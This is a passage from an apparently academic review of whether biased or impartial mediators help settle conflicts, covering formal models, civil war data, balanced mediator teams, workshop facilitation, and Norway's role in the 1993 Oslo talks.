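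The Falklands dispute is a fairly good example of the difference between a mediator's influence over its ally and its credibility with the other side. In 1982, American ties to Britain had made Haig's warnings easy to dismiss. According to Zartman, after Argentina returned to democracy, its government wanted the United States as a mediator because the Americans were close to Britain and might bring it to the table. Switzerland, which was unbiased, had made no progress. American diplomacy in the later 1980s helped to restore diplomatic relations, though it did not settle who owned the islands.

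### Who believes the mediator, and about what

In Kydd's model, bias makes a mediator believable only to the side the mediator favours. Chernomyrdin could warn Serbia about NATO, but on this theory NATO would have had little reason to believe him if he had said Serbia would never give in. The physicist who favours a ban on missile tests could persuade the delegation proposing the ban that its opponents would walk out over a particular clause. The opponents would be more sceptical if she told them that the delegation would not compromise.

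One remedy, which Kydd does not model, is a balanced team of mediators in which each side hears bad news from the member who favours that side. A single mediator might achieve something similar when the talks cover several issues. Kydd briefly mentions a mediator who agrees with one party on one issue and with the other party on another.

Suitable mediators are also hard to find, because they have to favour one side but know something about the other that the favoured side does not. Haig probably understood British intentions better than Galtieri did because he had worked with British officials for years, but Kydd thinks those years also helped to make him pro-British.

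Kydd acknowledges that he models only one of a mediator's tasks, warning a party about its opponent's resolve. Mediators also propose terms, manage the agenda, flatter people and offer rewards, and he does not claim that warnings matter more than these. In a problem-solving workshop where no offer is being considered, such warnings may hardly come up. He also admits that his mediator somewhat resembles an adviser to player 1, but replies that real mediators often advise the parties this way.

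### Where the mediator's information comes from

The mediator in Kydd's model simply receives a signal. Kydd suggests that real mediators might learn about a party from research, conversations with third parties or spies. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, finds this implausible in Haig's case. Haig presumably learned that Britain would fight from Margaret Thatcher's government, which wanted Argentina to believe it. Galtieri could therefore have doubted the message even if he had thought Haig completely honest.

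Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove more generally that a mediator who knows only what the parties say cannot achieve anything that the parties could not achieve by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's bias and however many private meetings there are. The proof applies to disputes in which each side is unsure of the other's cost of fighting and nobody can force a settlement on either side.

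An example in their article shows why. Country 1's cost of war is 0.1. Country 2's cost is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 can demand *p* + 0.1, which country 2 will always accept, or *p* + 0.5, which country 2 will accept only if its cost is high. The bigger demand carries a 50 per cent risk of war but is worth *p* + 0.2 on average, so country 1 makes it. If country 2's cost is high, it wants country 1 to believe the cost is low, because it would then face the smaller demand. It will therefore not reveal a high cost to a mediator who may pass it on. If the mediator keeps the secret, country 1 learns nothing. Either way, country 1 still makes the bigger demand.

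The theorem does not show that every mediator is useless. It covers uncertainty about costs and resolve, and Fey and Ramsay note that other researchers reach different results when the parties are unsure who would win. It also does not rule out a role for mediators who have their own information. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American official Robert Gates shared findings from American intelligence and war games with both governments to show that neither would gain from a war. Private facilitators rarely have such information. If a facilitator learns about a government's resolve only from that government's delegation, choosing a facilitator biased towards the other side will not make the information more reliable.

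Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues accept Kydd's point that bias can make a mediator credible but add other sources of credibility. A democratic government, for example, risks more by deceiving the parties because its own press is more likely to find out. So an unbiased mediator might also be believable if it has enough to lose by lying.

### Unbiased or in favour of a compromise

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, built on an early draft of Kydd's model and came to the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. The disagreement is partly about what "impartial" means, since Rauchhaus calls mediators impartial if their preferred settlement lies between the two that are realistically on offer.

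In the worked example, player 1 might keep 0.50 or 0.42. Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preference between these outcomes, but an impartial mediator in Rauchhaus's sense might think 0.46 would be best. Such a mediator has some reason to tell player 1 not to give too much away, as well as a reason to avoid a fight. Under certain conditions this is enough to make the mediator honest. The two models are therefore consistent, and in both, a mediator who cares only about avoiding war will not be believable.

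Rauchhaus's impartial mediator thinks a compromise is best, which is a view on the substance, so this mediator is not neutral in the ordinary sense. The mediator is more like Kelman, who wanted an agreement that met both peoples' needs, than like the panel member who wants only an end to the fighting. The result gives some support to third parties with convictions, provided they favour a settlement between the two sides' positions.

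### When the problem is trust

Kydd himself found that bias is harmful when the mediator has a different job, which is to tell each side whether the other can be trusted. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) considers two parties who would both gain from keeping an agreement but fear that the other will cheat. For instance, a rebel army may be willing to disarm but worry that the government will then attack it. The mediator knows something about whether each side is trustworthy.

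A mediator who wants only an agreement will vouch for everyone. A mediator who favours the government, and would be glad to see it take advantage of the rebels, will vouch for the government even when it plans to cheat. This mediator can honestly warn the government about the rebels, but cannot credibly reassure the rebels about the government. A mediator is believable to both sides only if it prefers no agreement to one in which either side exploits the other. Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse". It usually wants a moderate settlement and does not fear renewed fighting so much that it would prefer any agreement to none. The published version, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), reaches the same conclusion.

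The two models are compatible because they concern different messages. A warning that the other side will fight unless you concede is more believable from a mediator who favours you, but an assurance that the other side will keep its word if you disarm is not believable from a mediator who favours them. Many peace processes need both messages, and a mediator chosen to give the warning may be the wrong person to give the assurance.

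A mediator's reputation can make up for some bias. In a repeated version of the trust model, the parties never again hire a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheated. A mediator who expects more work therefore has a reason to be careful, unless the bias is so strong that helping one side to cheat is worth losing that work. Kydd uses this to explain why people in Central America might prefer Wehr and Lederach's insider-partials to outsiders who will soon leave. His opposite example is President Clinton's mediation between Israelis and Palestinians at Camp David in 2000. Clinton stood to gain enormously from success and was unlikely to get a comparable chance again, so he had less to fear from being wrong about either side.

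### Whether the other side will accept a biased mediator

Kydd's models begin after the parties have chosen a mediator, but in practice the disfavoured party can refuse the mediator. *Biased Mediation* (2024), a working paper on how parties select mediators, finds that when the parties are very uncertain about each other, they will accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too great. The mediator recommends a larger share for the favoured party, but the disfavoured party gets a lower risk of war in return, which may be a reasonable bargain if war would be very destructive. Once accepted, biased mediators in this model prevent conflict as well as unbiased ones, but no better.

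Salamanca studies a situation in which one party has secret information and the other has to make a decision, such as a rebel group that knows its own strength and a government deciding what reforms to offer. The mediator is bound to a communication plan that both sides know, so the mediator's honesty is not in doubt. Which side the mediator favours usually makes no difference, but it matters when the two sides' interests are far apart and the government has little reason to fear that the rebels are misrepresenting their strength. In that case, a mediator who favours the government can convey useful information, whereas one who favours the rebels protects them by revealing nothing, and the mediation fails.

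The rebels may accept a pro-government mediator even when some of them would be better off without one. Refusing could suggest that they had something to hide, so rebels with awkward secrets accept the mediator, as do those with none. They can safely refuse only if the mediation would hurt them whatever their secret was, because a refusal then reveals nothing. A party's consent is therefore weak evidence that it considers the mediator fair, since it may have agreed only to avoid revealing information to its enemy.

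## What past mediations show about biased and unbiased mediators

Formal models can explain how a biased mediator might help. To find out whether biased mediators have done better in practice, political scientists have compared large numbers of past mediations. They record who mediated, which side, if any, the mediator had supported, and usually whether the parties reached an agreement. Most of this work covers civil wars, the most common kind of armed conflict in recent decades.

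### Friends of the government and friends of the rebels

Svensson (2007) studied mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2003. He classed mediators as biased if they had previously supported one side, and looked at whether the parties reached a negotiated settlement. Mediators who had supported the government made a settlement more likely, but those who had supported the rebels had no effect, according to Menninga's (2023) summary in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*.

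Svensson explains why a friend of the government can be useful to rebels by looking at what each side gives up. A government that signs a peace deal usually has to grant the rebels recognition and some power. The rebels promise in return not to exploit these gains, but they cannot guarantee it, so the government may refuse a deal that the rebels would have kept. General Gowon had a similar worry in Nigeria when he opposed a ceasefire that might have let Biafra rearm.

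Svensson calls this a "rebel-sided commitment problem" and argues that rebels can reduce it by accepting a mediator who favours the government. Such a mediator has little reason to overlook cheating by the rebels, so the government can more easily believe the terms are safe if the mediator thinks they are. A mediator who favours the rebels would not give the government this reassurance.

This argument applies mainly to the signing of an agreement. Once the rebels have disarmed, they may have more to fear from a broken promise than the government does, and they might then want one of the mediators to favor them.

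Svensson's findings on neutral mediators are less consistent. *Elusive Peacemakers*, his doctoral dissertation, found that biased or interested mediators made settlements more likely, while neutral mediators were not associated with success. In 2013 he wrote that neutral mediators are also associated with settlements, though weaker ones. The periods studied may explain the difference, since the dissertation uses one dataset from after the Second World War and another from after the Cold War.

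### What biased mediators get into an agreement

In 2009 Svensson compared the terms of peace agreements signed in civil wars since 1989. Agreements with biased mediators more often provided for power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians, and security guarantees from outsiders. Mediators who favoured the rebels were more likely than neutral ones to produce political power-sharing and outside guarantees. Those who favoured the government more often produced regional power-sharing and amnesties for the government's side. Mediators who favoured the rebels therefore seem to have influenced what a settlement contained, although the earlier study found that they had not made one more likely.

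Svensson thinks this is because neutral mediators hurry towards any agreement that ends the war, while biased mediators hold out for clauses that protect their side. Biased mediators may also be able to make their own side concede. Lee describes how Kissinger's talks between Egypt and Israel stalled in March 1975. The United States then refused to sign new arms deals with Israel until Egypt and Israel concluded the Sinai Interim Agreement that September.

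But a biased mediator may be a sign that a far-reaching agreement is coming, rather than its cause. Svensson argues in *Luxory of Choice*, the final report on a research project, that governments and rebels look for a friendly mediator when they expect to make large concessions. If so, their agreements would have been more far-reaching than usual no matter who mediated.

Svensson also judges the quality of an agreement by whether it contains clauses that earlier research had linked to durable peace, not by how long the peace lasted. Some of these clauses have drawbacks. An amnesty makes it easier for leaders to sign, but Svensson acknowledges that it also lets people who abused human rights go free.

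### Studies that reach other conclusions

Rauchhaus tested his model against data in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* and found that impartial mediators were more effective, as the model predicted. He also found that mediation works better than other kinds of third-party intervention, including coercion.

In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) also considers biased mediators relatively ineffective, and argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. This would make sense if governments mediate mainly when they have an ally to protect, because many volunteers would then be biased and, in his view, less effective. But his evidence that bias makes mediators less effective is qualitative, and he offers it only to show that the claim is plausible.

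Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, finds that major powers can succeed with a strong bias or with none, but tend to fail with a mild one. If a power strongly favours one side, both sides expect it to enforce a settlement by force, so they are likely to reach one. A power with no favourite looks for terms that both can accept. If a power has only a mild preference, the parties doubt that it will use force. Favretto supports this with a formal model and with American and British interventions in the Balkans, a small sample from one region. In this account, strong bias helps only mediators that have an army.

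Burcu Savun's 2008 study took account of what mediators knew about the dispute, and Lee reads its results as support for Kydd's (2003) claim that biased mediators are more believable. Savun separates absolute bias, a mediator's closeness to one side considered alone, from relative bias, which compares the mediator's relations with the two sides. A state that arms both sides equally has a strong absolute bias towards each but no relative bias. Savun argues that relative bias matters more for the outcome.

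Lee's own study covers 294 mediations between 1945 and 1999 in which a state mediated a dispute between other states. Lee scored mediators separately for impartiality and for their interest in the dispute. Neither score by itself accounted for success, but the sum of the two did. Lee argues that impartiality makes the parties trust the mediator's fairness, while interest makes them trust its capacity, because a mediator with something at stake will commit more resources to reaching a settlement. A mediator who is weak on one can therefore make up for it with the other. However, adding the scores assumes that a given amount of interest always makes up for the same lack of impartiality, and a party that feels cheated may not accept any amount of aid as compensation.

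Laboratory experiments can avoid one problem with all these studies, because the experimenters decide which negotiators get which mediator. In 1996 Peter Carnevale and Sharon Arad, psychologists who worked with such experiments, distinguished a mediator's ties to one side from favouritism in the mediator's proposals, and a mediator may have the ties without showing the favouritism. They argued that ties can even help with both parties, since the favoured one concedes to keep the mediator's friendship and the other cooperates to win it. But they also discussed the Beagle Channel dispute, in which Chile and Argentina preferred a mediator without such ties, rejecting American mediation and accepting the Vatican instead. Experiments can isolate the effect of a mediator's behaviour, but the volunteers don't risk losing a war and have no history with the mediator.

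### Why the studies disagree

Outside the laboratory, parties and mediators choose each other, which can make one kind of mediator look better than another when both are equally good. Suppose every mediator settles 60 per cent of easy wars and 20 per cent of hard ones. If neutral mediators take on 20 easy wars and 80 hard ones, they will settle 28 of the 100. If biased mediators take on 80 easy wars and 20 hard ones, they will settle 52. The biased mediators will seem almost twice as effective only because they took on more easy wars.

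The way mediators are chosen in practice may make either kind look more effective than it is. If parties ask for biased mediators when they are ready to make large concessions, as Svensson argues, biased mediators will look better than they are. Insider-partials also tend to have easier cases. In their study of unarmed conflicts, Svensson and Lindgren found that insiders mediated much more often in the less intense ones, while outsiders got the more severe ones. Even after allowing for this, they found that insider-partials improved the chances of a negotiated settlement.

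Researchers can correct for such choices statistically. Lee, for example, estimates both which disputes get a mediator and how the mediations turn out. But the correction is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and a government may agree to mediation for reasons that no data set records, such as the secret exhaustion of its army.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions, since Svensson judges bias by past support and Kydd by present preferences. Svensson also counts a group of mediators as biased if any one of them is, so some of his biased cases had a neutral mediator working alongside a biased one. Some of the success he attributes to bias may therefore be due to mixed teams.

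Familiarity may also explain some of the results. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* (2020) proposes that experienced diplomats are more effective if they know the country and the combatants well and have connections with civil society. A state that has supplied a rebel movement for years will probably know its commanders. Its success as a mediator could come from this knowledge, which a neutral state could acquire in other ways.

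### Teams with a friend on each side

Menninga reports that almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 had more than one mediator. Studies of whether "the mediator" was biased overlook this. Menninga's measure of "mediation balance" combines the biases of everyone who mediated in the same conflict at the same time. An effort is balanced if it includes a mediator who favours the government and another who favours the rebels.

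Such a team might give each side a friend whose warnings it can believe and some protection if the other side breaks its word. That protection matters because complying with an agreement often leaves a party weaker and easier to attack. Svensson's government-biased mediator deals mainly with the government's fear of the rebels, whereas a balanced team can also address the rebels' fear of the government.

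Menninga finds that balanced efforts made a signed agreement more likely, but only when there were few mediators. With a large group, the parties can shop around for the mediator who offers the best terms, they may hear different things from different people, and each mediator can leave the hard work to the others. In Burundi, many mediators failed to coordinate and sent the parties conflicting signals, which undermined the peace process.

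Balance also affected whether an agreement stopped the violence, but in ways that Menninga had not expected, so the finding about signatures can't be assumed to hold for peace. In Angola, for example, the United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations to broker the Lusaka Protocol of 1994. During the Cold War the Americans had backed the UNITA rebels and Moscow had backed the government, so each side had a former patron among the mediators. The parties signed, but the country was back at full-scale war by the end of 1998.

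Balance between mediators may also be a sign that conditions favour an agreement rather than the cause of one. When the patrons of both sides are willing to mediate together, they may already want the war to end. The end of the Cold War, for example, gave Washington and Moscow less reason to keep paying for the war in Angola.

*Leanings and Dealings*, a study of every civil war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, reports findings similar to Menninga's. It measures an organisation's bias by the support its member states gave to the warring sides. Organisations whose members supported both sides had more success than those whose members stayed disinterested. Few organisations were neutral in this sense.

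This result is hard to explain by relative bias alone. Relative bias is zero both for an organisation whose members support both sides equally and for one whose members support neither, but the first kind did better. Caring about both sides apparently helped more than caring about neither, much as advocates of multipartiality would expect.

The comparison with multipartiality holds only in part, though, because the study measures support from governments, not from the people running the talks. Organisations with significant trade leverage also did better. States that support a warring side can threaten to withdraw that support, so part of the benefit of having members on both sides may be influence over both. An impartial envoy who could call on those states for help might do just as well.

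Neutral mediators can help by recruiting a biased one, a benefit that doesn't show up when the two types are compared. Svensson gives the example of Sweden, which in the late 1980s mediated between the PLO and the United States, Israel's main supporter, instead of between Palestinians and Israelis. He credits this with helping to turn the United States from a supporter of one side into a peacemaker, and writes that many people now consider it a more lasting achievement than the secret talks Norway later hosted in Oslo. That judgement is debatable, since the Oslo talks at least produced the Palestinian Authority.

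### States that fight in a war and offer to mediate it

Support for a warring side can go as far as joining the war. In *Taking the bull by the horns*, Nathan, Aeby and colleagues (2025) examined nine peace processes for the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the Kroc Institute in the United States. In each, nearby states had sent troops or arms into a conflict or sheltered rebels. The researchers judged one process, in Central America, a full success because it provided a basis for ending the wars there. They rated two, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Yemen, partial successes and the other six failures.

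In some of the failures, states that were fighting also acted as mediators. Russia, Iran and Türkiye led the Astana talks on ending Syria's civil war, in which all three were militarily involved. According to the researchers, they propped up President Assad's regime, managed the conflict in their own interests and undermined the UN's mediation. In South Sudan, IGAD, an organisation of East African states, mediated from 2013 to 2015. One member, Uganda, gave the government military support while another, Sudan, sent ammunition to the opposition.

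IGAD and the Astana group both had members on each side of the conflicts they mediated. In the Astana group, Türkiye supported Syrian rebels while Russia and Iran fought for Assad. By the measures that Menninga and *Leanings and Dealings* use, this balance should have been an advantage. But IGAD's members could not agree on a strategy or put effective pressure on the warring parties, and their heads of state gave the mediators too little support. Some South Sudanese parties also thought the mediation was biased. Including allies of each side does little to help a mediation if those allies use the talks to pursue the war.

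Nathan and colleagues assume that no state or international organisation is ever disinterested. They note that neighbouring states are often effective mediators because they know the parties and want stability in the region. In their view, a legitimate mediator may promote its own interests but must also genuinely want to help the parties resolve their conflict.

The sample consists of wars in which neighbours were fighting, and such wars are harder to settle whoever mediates. Nine cases cannot show how much of the failure was due to the mediators. The explanation of how IGAD became paralysed is more convincing than the count of successes and failures.

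### The United States between Russia and Ukraine

The United States is not fighting in Ukraine, but its efforts to end the war have raised similar doubts. In September 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe and envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner took part in a new round of shuttle diplomacy. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. no longer seen as honest broker on Russia–Ukraine* (2026) summarises an analysis by CNN, which saw little sign of US neutrality. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had partly blamed high oil prices on Ukraine's attacks on Russian infrastructure, and President Trump had long praised President Putin.

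CNN described a recurring pattern in which the Americans talk with Putin and then produce a proposal that strongly reflects Russia's goals. President Zelenskyy objects, and the Americans show their frustration with him. They then water the proposal down until Russia rejects it.

Touval and Zartman thought a biased mediator was useful when it could get its friend to concede. If CNN is right, the United States has so far not done this with Russia. But CNN stressed that no outsider knows exactly what passes between Trump and Putin, so the Americans may have pressed Russia privately. The evidence is one broadcaster's interpretation of a process that was still under way, as reported by a Ukrainian news site.

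The case also shows that which side a mediator appears to favour can depend on how bias is measured. The United States armed Ukraine for years, so a researcher who judged bias by previous support would class it as biased towards Ukraine. CNN looked at the proposals and public statements and concluded that the United States leaned towards Russia.

A mediator can also have a large stake without clearly favouring either side. The agreement that the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda signed in Washington in December 2025 was part of a package that gave the United States extensive access to Congolese minerals. Karapetyan and Eickhoff discuss the agreement in *Transactional deal-making* and see a real risk that mediators will take over peace processes to advance their own material interests. Most statistical studies of bias would not detect such interests, because they measure which side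 the mediator supported and not what the mediator stood to gain.

### How much carries over to unofficial workshops

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mediators, often governments and international organisations, who help the parties negotiate an agreement. A problem-solving workshop does not usually produce an agreement, and its facilitator has no aid to offer, weapons to withhold or troops to guarantee the terms. Several of the supposed benefits of bias therefore do not apply. The facilitator cannot protect one side by inserting a clause, because no agreement is being drafted, and cannot make a friendly government concede by threatening its arms supply.

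Svensson's commitment argument also fits poorly with workshops and with talks between states. It depends on a government's fear of what rebels will do with the power and recognition that a settlement gives them. Workshop participants cannot grant power or recognition. Two established states already have the recognition that rebels want, although each may still fear that the other will break a promise.

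Menninga's result only weakly supports using balanced teams of facilitators, as Kelman and Saunders did. Menninga's mediators did not necessarily coordinate, while Kelman and Saunders chose their teams deliberately and ran the meetings with them. An Arab-American professor could help Palestinians trust the process, but could not guarantee anybody's security. The danger of having too many mediators seems more likely to apply to these teams, since mixed messages can confuse people whether or not the mediators have military power. Emery complained that there were too many academics in the room at Burton's first workshop.

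The claim that bias can make a mediator more believable might also apply to workshops, if a participant asks the facilitator what the other side would really do. But a workshop can succeed by changing what a few influential people understand about their opponents, and that would count as no settlement in the studies' data.

Svensson also helped run an experiment closer to this kind of work. In Ethiopia, he and Karen Brounéus randomly selected participants from people interested in joining a Sustained Dialogue, the kind of dialogue that Saunders developed. This let them separate the effect of the dialogue from the character of the people who choose to attend. But they did not randomise who facilitated, so the experiment could not show whether a facilitator's loyalties make any difference.

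## Whether equal treatment is fair when the parties are unequal

A rule can apply equally to both sides and still suit one of them better. A limit of twenty minutes each gives enough time to a foreign ministry whose lawyers wrote the draft under discussion, but probably not to a rebel movement that first saw the draft that morning and has to explain what is wrong with it. A facilitator who enforces the limit treats both sides alike, and may have no opinion about the draft or stake in it. The objection that equal treatment can be unfair therefore applies to both impartiality and neutrality, and replacing the facilitator would not resolve it.

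### The first account told

In *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) found a version of this problem in disputes between ordinary people. They taped more than 30 community mediation sessions in western Massachusetts and interviewed 15 mediators. They assumed that neutrality was a feature of the conversation, not of the mediator's character, so they studied how mediators handled the parties' stories.

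Garcia, Vise and Whitaker explain in *Disputing Neutrality* (2002) that whoever speaks first uses the chance to present their own position as right and the other person's as wrong. The second speaker then has to answer an accusation. Cobb and Rifkin report that in 24 of 30 sessions, the second speaker simply denied or refuted the first story. The mediator tends to make this worse unintentionally by asking about the issues the first story raised. In the missile talks, if the delegation that wants a ban opens by describing the tests as reckless, its opponents may spend their equal time insisting that they are careful, when they might have preferred to talk about why they need the missile.

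The figure of 24 in 30 may not reflect speaking order alone, because the person with the complaint often speaks first in this kind of mediation. Someone accused of damaging a neighbour's fence will probably deny it whether they speak first or second. The researchers taped real sessions and did not vary the order, so they could not separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of being the accuser. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard later found no significant correlation between speaking order and how equally the parties felt treated. The advantage of speaking first may be small, or people may not notice it.

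The weaker party may speak first if it is the one complaining, but speaking first favours the stronger side when that side customarily opens the meeting, as a boss or a host government might. Guinee (2018), in *Power and Narrative in Groups and Meetings*, adds Cobb's point that cultural resonance helps make a story coherent. A delegation may need less time to make sense if the facilitator already half knows its account from the newspapers.

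To counter the first speaker's story, the mediator has to help the second speaker tell a different story, not just rebut the first. According to Guinee, Cobb recommends meeting each person privately before the joint session to help them develop a complete account. The mediator should also intervene as the parties tell their stories, so that the final version includes everyone's contributions.

A mediator who tries to keep unequal parties in balance will sometimes work harder for one than for the other. Many mediators already accept that in principle. According to *Neutrality in Irish mediation, one concept, different meanings*, Cobb and Rifkin found two ideas of neutrality in training materials and interviews, impartiality and "equidistance". Equidistance allows a mediator to favour one party at times to keep the two in balance. Rifkin and other colleagues saw a contradiction between impartiality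 and equidistance. Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, replied that equidistance should not be part of the definition of neutrality. Removing it would resolve the contradiction in the definition, but a mediator would still have to decide whether to help the party who is struggling.

### Better relations or a hearing for the injustice

Nadim Rouhana and his colleagues raise a similar objection to the agenda of workshops between unequal groups. They argue that participants from the stronger group mainly want better relations, while those from the weaker group want to discuss the injustice. The groups disagree about whether they have a bad relationship or one of them is wronging the other. A facilitator who tries to be fair by asking both groups about their fears and their misperceptions of each other is assuming that the problem is a bad relationship. *Group identity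 and power asymmetry in reconciliation processes* (Rouhana, 2004) discusses this problem for Israelis and Palestinians.

Şen and Coşkan, in *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report*, cite a 2008 study by Shnabel and colleagues for the view that minorities need empowerment from reconciliation, while majorities need acceptance. A friendly weekend together could therefore give the majority the acceptance it needs without empowering the minority.

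Mediators' habits of speech may also favour one agenda. Cobb's *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation* re-examined 30 taped sessions from the neutrality research. In 80 per cent of the sessions in which someone told a story of violence, the talk moved from the speaker's rights to the speaker's needs. An unmet need, unlike a violated right, does not imply that anyone is to blame. Kelman's team similarly restated the Palestinians' demand for recognition of the PLO as a need to choose their own leaders.

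The stronger group can refuse to attend a workshop that puts injustice first. Few people will give up a weekend to hear their country accused of injustice, and a workshop can do little for the weaker group unless influential people from the stronger one take part. The groups may also disagree about which of them is weaker. Rouhana's argument does not settle which agenda a facilitator should choose, but it shows that the choice is substantive, even if the facilitator thinks of it as administrative.

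One answer is to let the participants argue about the agenda openly before anyone sets it. The Inter-Tajik Dialogue came close to this, and starting with grievances did not make it fail. However, neither side was as dominant as Israel was over the Palestinians.

### Norway and the Oslo channel

In 1993, secret talks in Norway between Israel and the PLO led to the Oslo accord. Hilde Henriksen Waage, a historian at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, studied Norway's role in the talks for the Norwegian foreign ministry.

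Norway started out closer to Israel than to the PLO. Waage's *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (2005) describes it as one of Israel's staunchest supporters in Western Europe and among the last European countries to establish contacts with the PLO. PRIO's *'Peacemaking Is a Risky Business'* cites her earlier finding that these bonds with Israel were the most important precondition for Norway's role. The bonds also attracted the PLO. Its chairman, Yasser Arafat, first proposed Norway as a channel in 1979 and asked several more times in the 1980s, because it was close to both Israel and the United States and had a reputation for decency. This fits Touval and Zartman's view that a party might want its opponent's friend as a mediator.

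Israel showed little interest until the PLO was in trouble. The PLO had lost political standing and money from the Gulf states because it seemed to support Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait. Official talks in Washington, which excluded the PLO, had stalled. Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, thought the time was right for a deal, and the Norwegian offer let Israel explore the PLO's views without committing itself. The channel gave the PLO a way to regain political standing, with Arafat in direct control.

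The talks began in January 1993 between two Israeli academics and three PLO officials. The Norwegians booked the flights, paid the bills, kept the talks secret and stayed out of the room. They were careful to give both delegations the same cars, hotel rooms and time for presentations, and often the same food. Under the ground rules, both sides had to keep everything secret and avoid dwelling on past grievances, and either could retract any position.

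Waage counts the ground rules among the reasons these talks moved forward while those in Washington did not. But the ban on past grievances illustrates Rouhana's concern. It restrained both delegations, but it was a greater handicap for the one whose case rested on what had happened to its people.

By March the two sides had a joint draft, under which Israel would leave Gaza and an Egyptian, UN or multinational trusteeship would take over for a time. In May Israel replaced the academics with official negotiators. Its lawyer, Yoel Singer, who had spent twenty years with the Israeli army, wrote a new draft that suited Israel better. He removed the trusteeship, binding arbitration and the suggestion of Palestinian self-rule in East Jerusalem. When the Palestinians returned in July with 26 demands of their own, the Norwegians scolded them for going back on earlier agreements, though they had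 excused Israel's changes as "red lines" that everyone had to accept.

Norway had by now become a mediator. Its new foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, joined the negotiations and met Arafat twice in July. Arafat wanted a road between Gaza and the West Bank outside Israeli control. Holst told him that Israel would never agree and suggested the much vaguer phrase "safe passage", then let Peres know that Arafat would probably accept it. On 18 August the parties settled the last points of the accord in eight hours of telephone calls. Holst was with Peres in Stockholm, while Arafat was in Tunis and had to discuss legal wording in poor English. Waage writes that Holst and his colleagues were advising the Israelis, while the far less experienced PLO had no international advisers with it.

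She attributes this to Norway's lack of leverage over Israel, not to sympathy for it. Norway could promise the Palestinians aid and warn them that they were about to lose their chance, but it had nothing to offer Israel or threaten it with. If Israel walked out, the talks and Norway's role would end. Norway therefore had to stay acceptable to the stronger party first, and a facilitator without power can achieve "no more than the strongest party will allow". She repeated the point to Syse (2020), in *Searching the Archives for a Missing Peace*, adding that the United States stood behind Israel.

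Norway's stake in success probably mattered as well. An election was under way, the channel was no longer secret, and Holst was determined to get the accord signed. A third party who wants an agreement above all tends to press whichever side is easier to move, which is usually the side that needs the deal more. Holst could have favored neither Israel nor the PLO and still have put pressure on the PLO.

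Waage had full access to the ministry's files but found no records of the negotiations in the channel, so she relied on interviews and published accounts. She knew Holst's letters to Peres only from quotations in books, including one by Peres. This large gap in the evidence weakens her statement that there is no evidence of Norwegians urging the Israelis to see the Palestinian point of view. One of the letters is arguably a small exception, since Holst warned Peres that leaving the town of Jericho out of the deal would give Arafat an "impossible sales problem", and Jericho stayed in. But Peres himself told her that the Norwegians' job had been "softening the position of Arafat", and he meant it as praise.

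### The defence of the Norwegian role

Jan Egeland, Norway's deputy foreign minister during the talks, answered that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war. The PLO gained Israel's recognition and self-rule in Gaza and Jericho. Egeland also told Waage that Norway was constantly persuading the Israelis to negotiate, because they were reluctant and the Palestinians were "overeager". If so, Norway did put pressure on the stronger party to talk, though not to make particular concessions.

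The World's *Norway's secret weapon* (2016) reports that Egeland also thinks a small country working quietly can sometimes do better than "full-scale muscle-mediation", such as Richard Holbrooke's at Dayton on the war in Bosnia. The events of 1993 give this view some support. The Washington talks had a superpower's backing but made no progress, partly because the United States supported Israel's refusal to discuss topics that the Palestinians kept raising. No strong mediator willing to press Israel was available. A commentary in the Norwegian paper Ny Tid, though sympathetic to Waage's questions, accepts that Norway may have had no other role to play.

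Waage concedes much of this. She writes that Norway could play the role only on Israel's terms, and the PLO had accepted those terms too. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether Norway should have played it. She doubts that friendly facilitation suits such unequal parties, because it can create an illusion of equality. The accord left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later, and further progress depended largely on Israel's judgement of the Palestinians' performance.

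Norway's weakness excuses some of its conduct better than the rest. Norway could not have made Israel give up anything in Jerusalem. But it did not need power over Israel to treat two rewritten drafts the same way, or to suggest that the PLO bring an experienced international adviser to Tunis. Israel might have objected to the adviser or even left, but nobody knows because the Norwegians apparently never suggested one.

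### What a facilitator can do about it

Speaking order is the easiest thing to change. The delegations can take turns speaking first or toss a coin. Garcia and colleagues suggest that both parties give a short statement before either tells its full story, so that neither begins by answering the other. The mediator should also use the same words to invite each party's account. In larger meetings, Guinee suggests having everyone write down their view before the most senior person frames the discussion.

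The facilitator, or someone else, can go further and help each delegation prepare separately, working out its account and testing its proposals in private. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's separate workshops in Mali were similar. A facilitator who helps both sides this way will hear both sides' confidences and may become attached to arguments they helped write, so it may be wiser to give the job to someone who will not chair the meeting.

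An equal say over the agenda can mean that each side may veto topics or that each side may add them. With a veto, the side that is content with the present situation can keep every awkward subject out. If each side can add topics, the weaker one at least gets its main concern discussed. Even then, no agenda rule can stop a party from leaving. Israel warned that it would end the Oslo talks if the Palestinians pressed the question of Jerusalem.

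Expert advice would probably have helped the PLO most. A convener can pay for a lawyer or technical specialist whom the delegation chooses, so that the facilitator does not become one side's counsel. The stronger side may still resist, as Borge did in Managua when he tried to send away the indigenous delegation's American advisers.

Any of these measures can look like favouritism, and Garcia and colleagues recorded an example by chance. They were videotaping 30 mediation sessions for another purpose when a party to a small claim accused the mediator of bias. Sheila said she had lent Doreen $250 and a CD player and not got them back. Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a flat voice, while Doreen was calm and attentive. The mediator seems to have concluded that Sheila needed help.

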